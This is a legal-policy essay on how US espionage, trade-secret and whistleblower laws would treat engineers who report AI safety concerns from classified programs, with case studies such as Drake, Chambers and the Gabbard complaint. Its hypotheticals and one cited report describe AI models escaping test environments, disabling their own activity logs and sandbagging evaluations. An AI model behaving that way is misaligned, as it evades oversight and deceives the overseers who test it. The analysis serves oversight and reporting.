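Sentences for recent leaks have stayed in the same range. In June 2025 a judge sentenced CIA analyst Asif Rahman to 37 months in prison for disclosing documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. The documents had appeared on social media. In 2026 prosecutors brought at least four Espionage Act cases over disclosures to journalists. In January a federal grand jury in Maryland indicted government contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones on charges of transmitting and retaining national defense information. The same investigation led to a search of a Washington Post reporter's home. In April prosecutors charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran in North Carolina.

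The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor for the CIA, on 23 October. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) describes him as a systems developer who allegedly reached "far outside his own duties" for secret reports and gave them to a romantic partner who published a newsletter. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of this. The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026) reports that an FBI agent's affidavit draws on phone records, database logs, badge swipes and emails, and alleges that articles on at least five occasions mirrored classified reports. Circumstantial evidence can be enough for a conviction. In 2015 a jury convicted the former CIA officer Jeffrey Sterling largely on records of his contacts with a reporter, and he was sentenced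 to 42 months in prison. If a test result from a small AI compartment appeared in the news, the engineer who leaked it would be even easier to identify, since only a few dozen people might have seen it.

The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 prosecutors filed two Espionage Act charges against James Comey, who led the FBI until 2017, over a disclosure to The New York Times exactly ten years earlier. They accuse him of telling FBI staff to speak to a reporter to correct a Reuters story about the searching of Yahoo users' emails, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge hears arguments over James Comey's request*. He denies wrongdoing, and his lawyers say two earlier investigations found no grounds for charges.

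The prosecution of Comey may well fail because of the ten-year time limit. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that meeting the limit requires a grand jury indictment, but prosecutors filed a "criminal information", which no grand jury approves. The judge did not rule at a hearing on 30 October, and prosecutors told him they had found evidence from as late as April 2017, which could give them more time. The case was their third known attempt to charge Comey in 13 months, after Trump publicly demanded prosecutions of his perceived opponents.

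Even if the charges fail, they show how far prosecutors are willing to stretch the Act. According to the charges, Comey handed over no document himself and wanted to make a news story more accurate. The same theory would cover an AI program manager who asked a colleague to correct a reporter's mistake about a classified test. Officials also choose whom to charge, so an employee is not necessarily safe just because a similar disclosure went unprosecuted under an earlier administration.

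### Three disclosures from an AI program

Suppose an engineer with a clearance tests AI models for a military agency, and one of them breaks out of its closed test environment.

If she hands a reporter the classified evaluation report, prosecutors have a straightforward case. Because the report is a document, they need not prove that she had reason to expect harm. It describes a weakness in a military system, so it could be useful to an enemy, and her training and signed agreements are strong evidence that she knew the reporter had no right to it. Her wish to prevent a disaster would not be a defence. If she printed the report and took it home first, prosecutors could add a charge for removing it. Blacking out the system's name would help her only if the rest of the report revealed nothing damaging.

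If she gives the reporter no papers and just says, "A model escaped its test environment," prosecutors must prove the "reason to believe" element. They would argue that she knew the incident was classified and understood why, which might be enough under the Kiriakou ruling. Her lawyers would rely on *Rosen* and argue that a foreign government could do little with a sentence that names no system, method or agency. They would have a real chance. Each detail she added, such as the model's name or the fault it exploited, would weaken that defence. Putting the same words in an email might also weaken it, because prosecutors could treat the email as a "writing" and argue that they no longer had to prove "reason to believe".

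If the model's developer had already announced the escape, repeating the announcement would reveal little. But confirming that the same thing had happened on a military network would reveal something new, and prosecutors could argue that adversaries learned from it where to look.

If she says only "I resigned because the program is unsafe", she has probably committed no crime. The statement gives her opinion and a fact about her career, and it would be hard to show that an enemy could use it. The main exception is a program whose existence is secret, because her statement would confirm that it exists. The reporter will next ask what she means by "unsafe", and a truthful answer could disclose defence information. Separately from the Espionage Act, she could have trouble with the agency under her secrecy agreement, particularly if she put the statement in writing without submitting it for a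 review the agreement required.

### Trade secrets and the immunity for confidential reports

Different law applies to an engineer at a commercial AI company who has no access to government secrets. Her employer's test results may be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If she gives them to a reporter, the company can sue her. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that she meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and that she intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An unpaid warning to the public would rarely meet both requirements.

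Congress also gave company employees a protection that has no equivalent in the Espionage Act. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, added in 2016, a person is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. The rule covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements or lose the right to some damages.

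The immunity applies only if an employee discloses the information solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so a finding that a model is dangerous may not qualify unless she also suspects that someone broke the law. It does not cover telling a journalist or excuse other offences, such as breaking into a computer system to get the evidence, and its text does not bar a lawsuit for breach of contract. She may also have to prove that she qualifies before a court will dismiss the case. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee for taking documents, and he claimed immunity because he had handed them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

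Section 1833(b) does not protect an NSA tester who discloses classified information. A company engineer who found a fault in her employer's model and suspected a violation of law could describe it in confidence to a state attorney general without breaking trade-secret law. If the NSA tester described her own classified findings about the same fault to the same official, who had no clearance, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act. Section 1905 also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authorisation, trade secrets they learn at work, which could include those of a company that has lent the NSA its model. The penalty is up to a year in prison and mandatory removal from office.

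## Which AI dangers count as reportable under whistleblower law

An engineer who takes a safety concern to an official authorised to hear it avoids the charges that leakers face, but she can still lose her job. The law protects her from retaliation only if her report counts as a protected disclosure. Few American rules set a standard for how well operators must control a government AI system, so her most serious warning, that the system might escape their control, will often describe no violation. Her protection then depends on whether the law also covers reports of dangers that break no rule.

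### The categories in the Whistleblower Protection Act

The main law for civilian federal employees is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012. Section 2302(b)(8) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* protects an employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes is evidence of:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation
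- gross mismanagement, meaning a management decision that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to the agency's ability to do its job
- a gross waste of funds, meaning spending far out of proportion to any benefit the government could expect
- an abuse of authority, meaning an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official or the official's favourites
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

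The statute does not define these terms. The explanations of mismanagement, waste and abuse come from the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals.

Only the danger category can cover a situation in which nobody has behaved badly. If the law protected only reports of broken rules, organisations would have a reason to write fewer rules. Bullock and Arnold (2025) made this point about AI companies' safety policies in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, and it applies equally to an agency that has not yet written safety policies for its models.

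The employee's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts, including those she could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. She does not have to prove that she is right. This should help people in compartmented programs, because her belief can still be reasonable if another team had already repaired the fault but need-to-know rules kept her from learning about it.

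The observer must also conclude that "the actions of the Government" show the danger. An engineer who runs a military model will rarely have trouble meeting this requirement. A Homeland Security tester who finds a fault in a company's model might struggle to meet it, and her claim would be stronger if she could point to something the government did, such as approving the model for its own networks.

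An employee's motive does not matter, and she may make the report orally, off duty or to her own supervisor. Congress requires more of employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. If they make a report in the normal course of their duties, they must show that a manager acted in reprisal for it. That rule would cover an agency's internal investigator but probably not a model tester, because she looks for faults in software rather than misconduct by people.

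The Act does not cover the NSA, the CIA, the FBI or several other intelligence agencies. A Treasury employee working on the secret AI test could rely on it, but an NSA tester could not. Separate laws protect intelligence staff and many government contractors. Those laws also use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so the courts' reading of it matters to these workers too.

### How likely and how specific a danger must be

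The leading decision on that phrase involves Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told a Washington Post reporter in late 2003 that a lack of money and staff was putting the public at risk. She said the Baltimore-Washington Parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. Her agency put her on leave three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July.

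The Merit Systems Protection Board treated her remarks as a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if the agency's choice was not debatable among reasonable people. An appeals court ruled in 2008 that this standard belongs to claims of gross mismanagement and not to claims of danger. When the case returned, that court's second ruling, the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), relied on three factors:

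- the likelihood that the danger will cause harm
- when the harm may occur
- the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences

Likelihood and timing determine how specific a danger is, and the consequences determine how substantial it is. A disclosure should not be protected if the harm could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions, and a harm in the near future counts for much more than a distant one. Because a danger must be both substantial and specific, a disclosure that is vague about how and when the harm would happen probably isn't protected, even if the consequences would be enormous.

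Chambers's remark about the parkway qualified as reportable because accidents are a serious danger, they had already increased, and she had named the cause. The court added that her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. She also said in the interview that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, but that remark did not qualify because the figure alone did not reveal a danger. The board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

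A danger can be reportable before it causes harm. The Federal Circuit cited the case of an employee at an agency that transported nuclear weapons, who objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. Her detailed account of the risks was enough for her case to proceed. The court also cited the case of a body armour designer who complained that the mines soldiers faced were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. The board protected his complaint. An AI tester would be in a similar position if she reported that her agency had tested its containment measures only on much weaker models than the one it was about to run.

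### Urgent concerns

Intelligence staff can also use a category called an urgent concern, which they may take to Congress through an inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, it means one of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity
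- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding from Congress, about a material fact relating to an intelligence activity
- reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against someone for reporting an urgent concern

The definition does not list dangers as a separate category, so an engineer would have to describe her model's behaviour as a serious problem or deficiency in the way an intelligence activity operates. In one respect this is easier to meet than the *Chambers* test, because the definition does not depend on how likely the harm is or when it might occur.

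A complaint can fail, however, if it doesn't concern an intelligence activity. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general accepted as urgent a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The Justice Department disagreed, partly because the call was not an intelligence activity. Congress has since widened the definition of an urgent concern to cover any federal intelligence activity, provided the problem is a matter of national security. Using an NSA model to search intercepted messages clearly qualifies. The secret benchmark is less certain, since the NSA helps to run it but uses it to assess American companies' products.

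### When a warning is only a policy disagreement

Both laws exclude policy disagreements, but in different ways. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a communication about a lawful discretionary policy decision is not a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it shows wrongdoing or danger in one of the five categories. Congress added this exception to the statute in 2012, after the Federal Circuit had held that a safety warning keeps its protection even when it involves a policy dispute. An engineer is therefore protected when she criticizes a lawful policy if she has evidence that it creates a substantial and specific danger.

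The definition of urgent concern excludes differences of opinion on public policy matters, with no exception for dangers. It also does not define "public policy matters", so an official who disliked a complaint could describe a technical warning as an opinion about policy.

### Four concerns under both tests

No court appears to have applied either definition to an AI system, so these results are predictions. They assume that the engineer works for an agency the relevant law covers and reports the danger to an official named in that law.

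| Concern | Whistleblower Protection Act | Urgent concern |
|---|---|---|
| Test records show that a model broke out of its closed environment | Probably passes if harm has occurred or is likely soon | Passes if the model is part of an intelligence activity |
| A manager falsified a safety test | Passes | Passes if the test is part of an intelligence activity |
| An engineer estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and colleagues dispute it | Probably fails | Probably fails |
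| An engineer opposes racing a rival state to build AGI | Fails | Fails |

A documented containment failure is not necessarily a harm. If the AI model escaped but stayed on the agency's own network, nobody outside has been hurt, so an engineer who reports it must show that harm is likely soon. She could do this by explaining which weakness the model exploited, whether anyone has repaired it and when the next test is due. She could also argue that the agency is violating a presidential memorandum that requires its AI systems to be controllable, though a court might not treat the memorandum as a law, rule or regulation.

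Harm is easier to show if the model reached outsiders' systems. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether the law would have protected a private-sector employee who saw the risk beforehand. A federal employee who had identified the weakness before a scheduled test would resemble the nuclear-transport employee and would have a good claim. If she had said only that such models might break out one day, a court would probably have called the danger speculative.

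An escape that exposed only military secrets might not qualify, because the Act refers to public health or safety, not national security. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill for private-sector AI workers, would include national security in its danger test.

The Act would protect an engineer who reported a falsified safety test even if the model turned out to be harmless, because a false entry in an official record may be a crime and ordering a subordinate to make one looks like an abuse of authority. If managers suppressed a result without altering it, she might be able to report it as censorship of scientific research. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees, lists such censorship as reportable when it also fits one of the five categories. For intelligence staff, a falsified test would probably count as a flagrant abuse. If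 an official then presented the result to Congress as genuine, the rule on false statements could apply as well.

She would have a weaker case against a manager who discarded a bad test run as a software error, since that may be an honest scientific judgement. Some models deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happened, nobody would have falsified anything, so she would have to show a danger instead.

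Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people, while her colleagues put the chance near zero. Her estimate implies 50,000 expected deaths, far more than the shortage of parkway patrols in *Chambers* could cause. But the court in that case asked whether harm had already happened or was likely in the reasonably foreseeable future, rather than multiplying probability by consequences. By the engineer's own estimate, the catastrophe is unlikely.

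By the standards of other dangerous technologies, 5% is a very high risk. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designs to show less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. A 5% chance of a meltdown in a single year would be 500 times that limit, and a court would be unlikely to dismiss an engineer's report of it as speculative. But a reactor engineer can calculate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas there is no comparable record for loss of control, so an estimate of 5% rests largely on judgement.

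Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe AI harms are. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that such disagreement, together with uncertainty about the nature and timing of the risks, may make a "substantial and specific danger" hard to prove.

In principle, disagreement among experts should not defeat the engineer's claim. She needs to show only that a disinterested observer *could* reasonably agree with her, and respected experts who share her view are good evidence of that. In practice, disagreement makes a claim of gross mismanagement very hard to win, because a policy choice that experts defend is debatable among reasonable people. The agency can also call respected witnesses to say that the harm is remote, while she bears the burden of proving that her disclosure was protected. A judge might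 accept her 5% estimate as reasonable and still conclude that a 5% danger is not likely enough to count.

An employee would have a better claim if she reported the observations behind her estimate of the danger. Suppose the model switched off its activity log in three of forty runs, and the agency plans to connect it to a regional power grid next month. A report of those facts would concern one system and a near date, and it would not depend on settling the wider debate about AI.

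The urgent-concern test raises a similar problem. An inspector general could treat a complaint based on a 5% risk of a model escaping as a difference of opinion. Although escape itself is a factual matter, whether the risk is worth taking is a question of policy.

**Opposition to an AI race.** An engineer who thinks it is reckless to race a rival state disagrees with a decision that elected officials may lawfully make. Neither law protects that opinion, even if the stakes are high. She could still report facts about how the race is run. If managers cut the team monitoring a model from four people to two to meet a deadline, and dangerous incidents then increased, her report would closely resemble Chambers's remark about the parkway. If she added that the race itself was a mistake, that remark would probably be unprotected, like Chambers's budget figure.

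### The reasonable-belief proposal

Drawing on a 2025 paper by H. Wu, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes broadening "substantial and specific danger" in the 2013 law covering government contractors. The phrase would include a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident, which would help the engineer with the 5% estimate. Federal employees and people reporting urgent concerns would benefit only if Congress changed their laws too.

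Existing law already protects reasonable beliefs, so the important change is in what the belief must be about. At present an employee must reasonably believe that a danger is serious and fairly likely. Under the proposal she would need to believe that a catastrophe is less likely if she reports than if she stays silent:

P(catastrophe | report) < P(catastrophe | silence)

The engineer would qualify if she reasonably thought that a review could reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, and nobody would have to decide whether 5% was correct. The test would also discourage careless disclosures, because an engineer who published exactly how a model escaped would struggle to argue that she had made a catastrophe less likely. But Congress would need to keep the old test too, because a fault that might kill three people is a danger to the public but not a catastrophe.

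The main objection to a wider definition of danger is that it would protect every policy disagreement. Someone who opposes racing a rival state to build AI could reasonably believe that urging an inspector general to stop the race would make a catastrophe less likely. So could someone who wants to race faster because the rival might build an unsafe system first. The policy exclusion in the Whistleblower Protection Act would not solve this, because it makes an exception for reports of danger. If Congress applied the wider definition there, the exception would widen too.

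Overbroad protection has other drawbacks. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and could protect people who publish dangerous capabilities for others to copy. It suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated government office. These risks would be smaller in a secret program, because cleared staff already face strict limits on who may receive classified information. Managers could still face a legal dispute for transferring a persistent critic.

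That drawback is limited. Protecting the critic from punishment would not give her any power over the program, and under the Whistleblower Protection Act an agency can still discipline her if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. The objection still holds against the proposal as worded, because the only test is whether speaking up would help, and people on both sides of almost any argument about AI strategy believe that it would.

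Sayidali and colleagues think the existing phrase works well enough, since courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. *Chambers* supports them on severity, because an increase in traffic accidents was severe enough. It helps less on likelihood and timing, which are usually the weakest parts of a warning about loss of control.

Wording that Congress has used for railways may be a better compromise. Bullock and Arnold cite a federal law that protects railway workers who report, in good faith, "a hazardous safety or security condition". The phrase requires an existing condition but no particular probability of harm. A model that switches off its log would be such a condition, but a strategy of racing a rival would be hard to describe as one.

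Congress could combine this wording with the test in the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies. The test is whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would believe the report. A judge with no technical background would then have to consider how other AI engineers would interpret the log. The 5% estimate would still not qualify by itself, but the three failed runs it is based on would have a good chance of qualifying.

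## Whom a cleared employee may lawfully tell

An engineer whose warning meets one of these definitions must still take it to someone the law allows to hear it. The four possible recipients for classified concerns are a supervisor, an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and Congress. Her options depend mostly on her employer, so two people working on the same classified AI test may have different options.

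| Recipient | Tester at Homeland Security or the Treasury | Tester at the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with a clearance and need to know | Lawful, but with doubtful protection if the report is classified | Lawful, and protected under a separate law for intelligence staff |
| Inspector general | Her own department's | The NSA's, the Defense Department's or the intelligence community's |
| Office of Special Counsel | Yes, including classified reports | No |
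| Congress | Any committee, but with protection for only some classified information | The two intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general |

### Supervisors and inspectors general

A supervisor can often fix a fault fastest, and telling one who has the right clearance and need to know is not a leak. For most federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports to supervisors unless they contain information that an executive order requires the employee to keep secret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-342* explains a bill that would have covered classified reports to supervisors, but the Act's text in the U.S. Code contains no such change. The Act does protect classified reports to the Special Counsel, an inspector general or an official whom the agency head has designated. The separate law for intelligence staff covers reports to supervisors,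 up to the head of the agency, so the NSA tester is better protected when telling a supervisor.

An inspector general is more useful if the supervisor is the person who accepted the risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the official who oversees all the intelligence agencies may investigate mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. He can therefore look into an engineer's concern even if it does not qualify as urgent. Agencies cannot refuse him a document merely because of its classification or compartment, so he could check whether teams in separate compartments had seen the same fault, which the engineer could not do herself.

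Since December 2024, people without the proper clearance or access have also been able to give classified information to an inspector general without breaking a secrecy agreement, as long as they follow the security procedures. An engineer who came across another team's alarming test result could lawfully report it to an inspector general, but she still could not take a copy home.

The inspector general must keep her identity confidential unless he decides that disclosure is unavoidable, or unless he is telling Justice Department officials who are considering a prosecution. He works under the general supervision of the director of national intelligence. The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Homeland Security inspector general works under the secretary's direction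 in any investigation that needs sensitive intelligence information.

### The Special Counsel and the intelligence exclusion

The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from most civilian federal employees but does not investigate the dangers they report. The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether a report is substantially likely to be right. If it is, the employee's agency must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days, and the findings go to the president and the agency's congressional overseers. If a report contains secret foreign intelligence, the Special Counsel must instead send it to the president's national security adviser and the two intelligence committees. A Treasury tester could get a warning to those committees this way without her department's consent.

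An NSA tester can't use the Office of Special Counsel. Congress excluded agencies involved in intelligence from the 1978 law that created the first protections for federal whistleblowers, and it kept an exemption for national security information in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The executive branch has long argued that the Constitution gives the president control over national security secrets, and that disputes before outside bodies could expose them. That argument is not fully convincing, because the Special Counsel already receives classified reports from other departments. The exclusion also leaves presidents freer to decide who works in the intelligence agencies.

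The president can extend the exclusion to any unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, as long as he does so before the disputed personnel action. If he created an office to study rival states' AI systems, he could exclude its staff from the Act.

The Act also limits what other federal employees can safely tell Congress. They may take unclassified information to any committee. They may share classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A Homeland Security tester could have trouble meeting that condition when reporting a result from the secret AI benchmark, since the NSA, an intelligence agency, may have classified it.

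### The 1998 Act, step by step

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act covers contractors as well as employees. It works as follows, in the current text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*:

1. The employee files a written complaint, or the inspector general writes down what she says. NSA staff can go to the Defense Department's inspector general, either directly or through the NSA's own, who must pass the complaint on within seven days. They can also choose the intelligence community's inspector general, as can people on loan from other departments.
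2. She confirms that she intends to report to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and sends it with that decision to the head of the agency, or to the director of national intelligence if the intelligence community's inspector general received it.
3. The recipient has seven days to forward everything to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.

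The inspector general must tell the employee about each action on her complaint within three days. Before December 2024, the 14 days started when the inspector general received the complaint, as an older edition of the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* shows. Now they start only if she confirms that she plans to go to Congress.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first give the agency head a statement of the complaint and notice of her plan, then get and follow the head's directions for contacting the committees securely. Without those directions, she may tell the committees only that she has filed a complaint and when. The Act sets no deadline for the directions, and it bars courts from reviewing what the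 inspector general or agency head does under the procedure.

Even without delays, the procedure takes up to four weeks if a tester files through the NSA's inspector general and confirms her plan at once. The June order gives the government at most 30 days alone with a company's model, so if she found a serious fault in the first week, the model might go to the company's other partners before her complaint reached Congress.

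### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake joined the NSA as a senior executive in 2001. He and several colleagues objected that the agency had rejected ThinThread, a surveillance system built by its own staff, in favour of Trailblazer, a contractors' project. *National Security* (2025), by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group whose clients include Drake, says they considered ThinThread cheaper and better at protecting Americans' privacy. Drake told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional staff. When his colleagues complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002, he supplied evidence for the inquiry. The inquiry's report criticised the NSA's handling of the programs, and the agency ended Trailblazer in 2006.

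By then Drake had also begun talking to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste at the agency. He says he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with keeping national defense information there, obstructing justice and lying to investigators, but not with leaking. His defenders said that some of the papers came from his work with the inspector general. J. William Leonard, a former head of the government's classification oversight office, argued that one of them should never have been classified. The case collapsed just before trial, and Drake received a year's probation for misusing a government computer.

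The government did not prosecute Drake for his internal reports. But John Crane, a former official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped identify Drake to the Justice Department. Drake's case is a weaker guide to how well the formal procedure works, since much of what he did was outside it. It does show the legal risk an engineer may face if she keeps her own evidence. The December 2024 change would cover her conversation with an inspector general, but it did not change the rules on removing and keeping classified documents.

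### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

An intelligence employee filed the complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president on 12 August 2019. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found it credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, the last day allowed. Maguire then had seven days to forward it. Instead, his office asked the Justice Department whether he had to.

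The department's lawyers concluded on 3 September that the director did not have to send the complaint to Congress. The published version of their opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), argues that every step of the procedure requires an urgent concern, so the director has no duty to forward a complaint that isn't one. The lawyers added that an inspector general's job is to review the intelligence agencies' work, not the threats those agencies study, and they referred the complaint to the department's Criminal Division. Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed. After two weeks of political pressure, the administration let them read it on 25 September. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

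The Trump administration still maintains that Atkinson was wrong. In a 2026 press release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused him of exceeding his jurisdiction and relying on second-hand testimony. The complainant had heard about the call from others, and Atkinson had noted signs of possible political bias on the complainant's part. An AI tester's report of her own results would be harder to dismiss as second-hand.

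Congress responded to the dispute in 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is urgent, so the Justice Department could no longer override them by interpreting the definition differently. The amendment did not settle the department's older constitutional objection to laws that require officials to give classified information to Congress. The law on the intelligence community's inspector general includes the amendment in its text, but for the Defense Department's inspector general it appears only in the notes to the section that governs complaints. An NSA tester who expects a dispute over the definition may therefore have a stronger case with the intelligence community's inspector general.

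### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next major dispute became public in February 2026 and concerned the directions an employee needs before she can contact the committees. An intelligence employee had complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. CNN reported that the complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department (Bertrand, 2026).

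Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), from the complainant's lawyers, gives the fullest account of the dates. The lawyers say their client submitted a one-page complaint in April 2025, deliberately leaving out the most sensitive details, and completed it on 21 May with evidence that investigators had requested. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the client gave notice of a plan to contact Congress, and Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for directions.

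On 9 June Johnson considered new evidence and found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. The lawyers say that nobody told their client for almost eight months, although the law requires notice within three days. Meanwhile the inspector general's office asked for directions at least once a month without success. The "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the top members of the intelligence committees, saw the complaint on 2 February 2026, 241 days after the first request.

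Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. In Straight Arrow News' *Tulsi Gabbard responds to whistleblower claim that she hid complaint*, she says she knew of the complaint in June but learned only on 4 December that she had to provide security directions, and then acted immediately. The complainant's lawyers had written to her on 21 November, but through the inspector general, so both accounts could be true. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she adds that neither inspector general found the complaint credible, and that it had to stay in a safe because the complainant included highly sensitive intelligence. Her general counsel argued that the law sets no deadline for directions, and the complainant's lawyers conceded he might be technically correct.

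Christopher Fox, who succeeded Johnson, partly supported Gabbard. The Republic reported that he would not have called the complaint urgent but respected his predecessor's decision. He also described the underlying intelligence as the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint.

The complainant still could not meet the committees. In a letter of 24 February, the committees' leading Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, said that Gabbard had given the complainant no directions and that the complaint they saw was heavily redacted (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They also said her office had refused to give them the underlying report, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. They called that refusal unprecedented.

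Gabbard's explanation may account for much of the delay before December, but not for why the complainant was still waiting in late February. The gap in the Act would matter just as much if every official had acted in good faith, because it lets an agency keep a complainant waiting indefinitely without missing a legal deadline. Whistleblower Aid threatened to sue, but the ban on judicial review would be a serious obstacle. Its lawyers could argue that the ban covers only actions and that giving no directions is not an action.

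The law also made Gabbard responsible for handling a complaint about herself. Under the Defense Department procedure, an agency head who sees a conflict of interest can return a complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to other officials. The section on the intelligence community's inspector general has no such rule. An NSA engineer with a complaint about the director of national intelligence would therefore do better to start with the Defense Department's inspector general, while one with a complaint about the defense secretary might prefer the intelligence community's inspector general.

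The NSA, where Drake used to work, also responded publicly to the complaint. Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, stressing the duty to safeguard classified information and saying that the agency investigates mishandling. That is a normal policy, but an NSA employee considering a complaint could easily hear his statement as a warning.

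### The inspectors general after 2025

These procedures depend on inspectors general who are willing to contradict powerful officials. On 24 January 2025, Trump removed about 17 of them, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who receives concerns from NSA staff under the 1998 Act. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Trump said that such removals were common and that some of the officials had not been doing their job. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires.

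Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. Government lawyers argued that the Constitution lets the president remove them at will. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. New administrations often want their own people in senior posts, but the notice rule exists because inspectors general investigate the administration that employs them.

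Trump also removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Dellinger challenged his removal in court but dropped the case after an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case was pending.

Trump nominated Platte Moring, a lawyer, to succeed Storch. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, kept his post through the January dismissals. The intelligence community's post was already vacant because Thomas Monheim had left at the start of that month, and Johnson filled it temporarily. Fox, the current holder, won Senate confirmation in October (ODNI, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Welcomes Chris Fox as Intelligence Community Inspector General*, 2025). While Johnson was in charge, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office, though he continued to report to her. Whistleblower Aid quotes a Democratic congressman who said this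 threatened the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary replied that Kirk had found evidence of "overwhelming and intentional politicization" among the existing staff.

Fox now works under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also runs the Super Intelligence Force. If an intelligence employee complained about the force through Fox's office, the complaint would go to Clayton before it went to Congress. Fox might first have to decide whether the force's policy work is an intelligence activity.

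### What a committee could do with an AI warning

Suppose the House Intelligence Committee receives the warning and learns that a model on an NSA network has been disabling its own logs. The committee could question the agency's leaders in a closed hearing, demand the test records and ask for a demonstration in front of cleared staff. It could also try to write conditions into the classified part of the annual intelligence bill or halt the model's funding, though either would need the support of the rest of Congress. The leaders of either party on the intelligence committees can also request the inspector general's reports.

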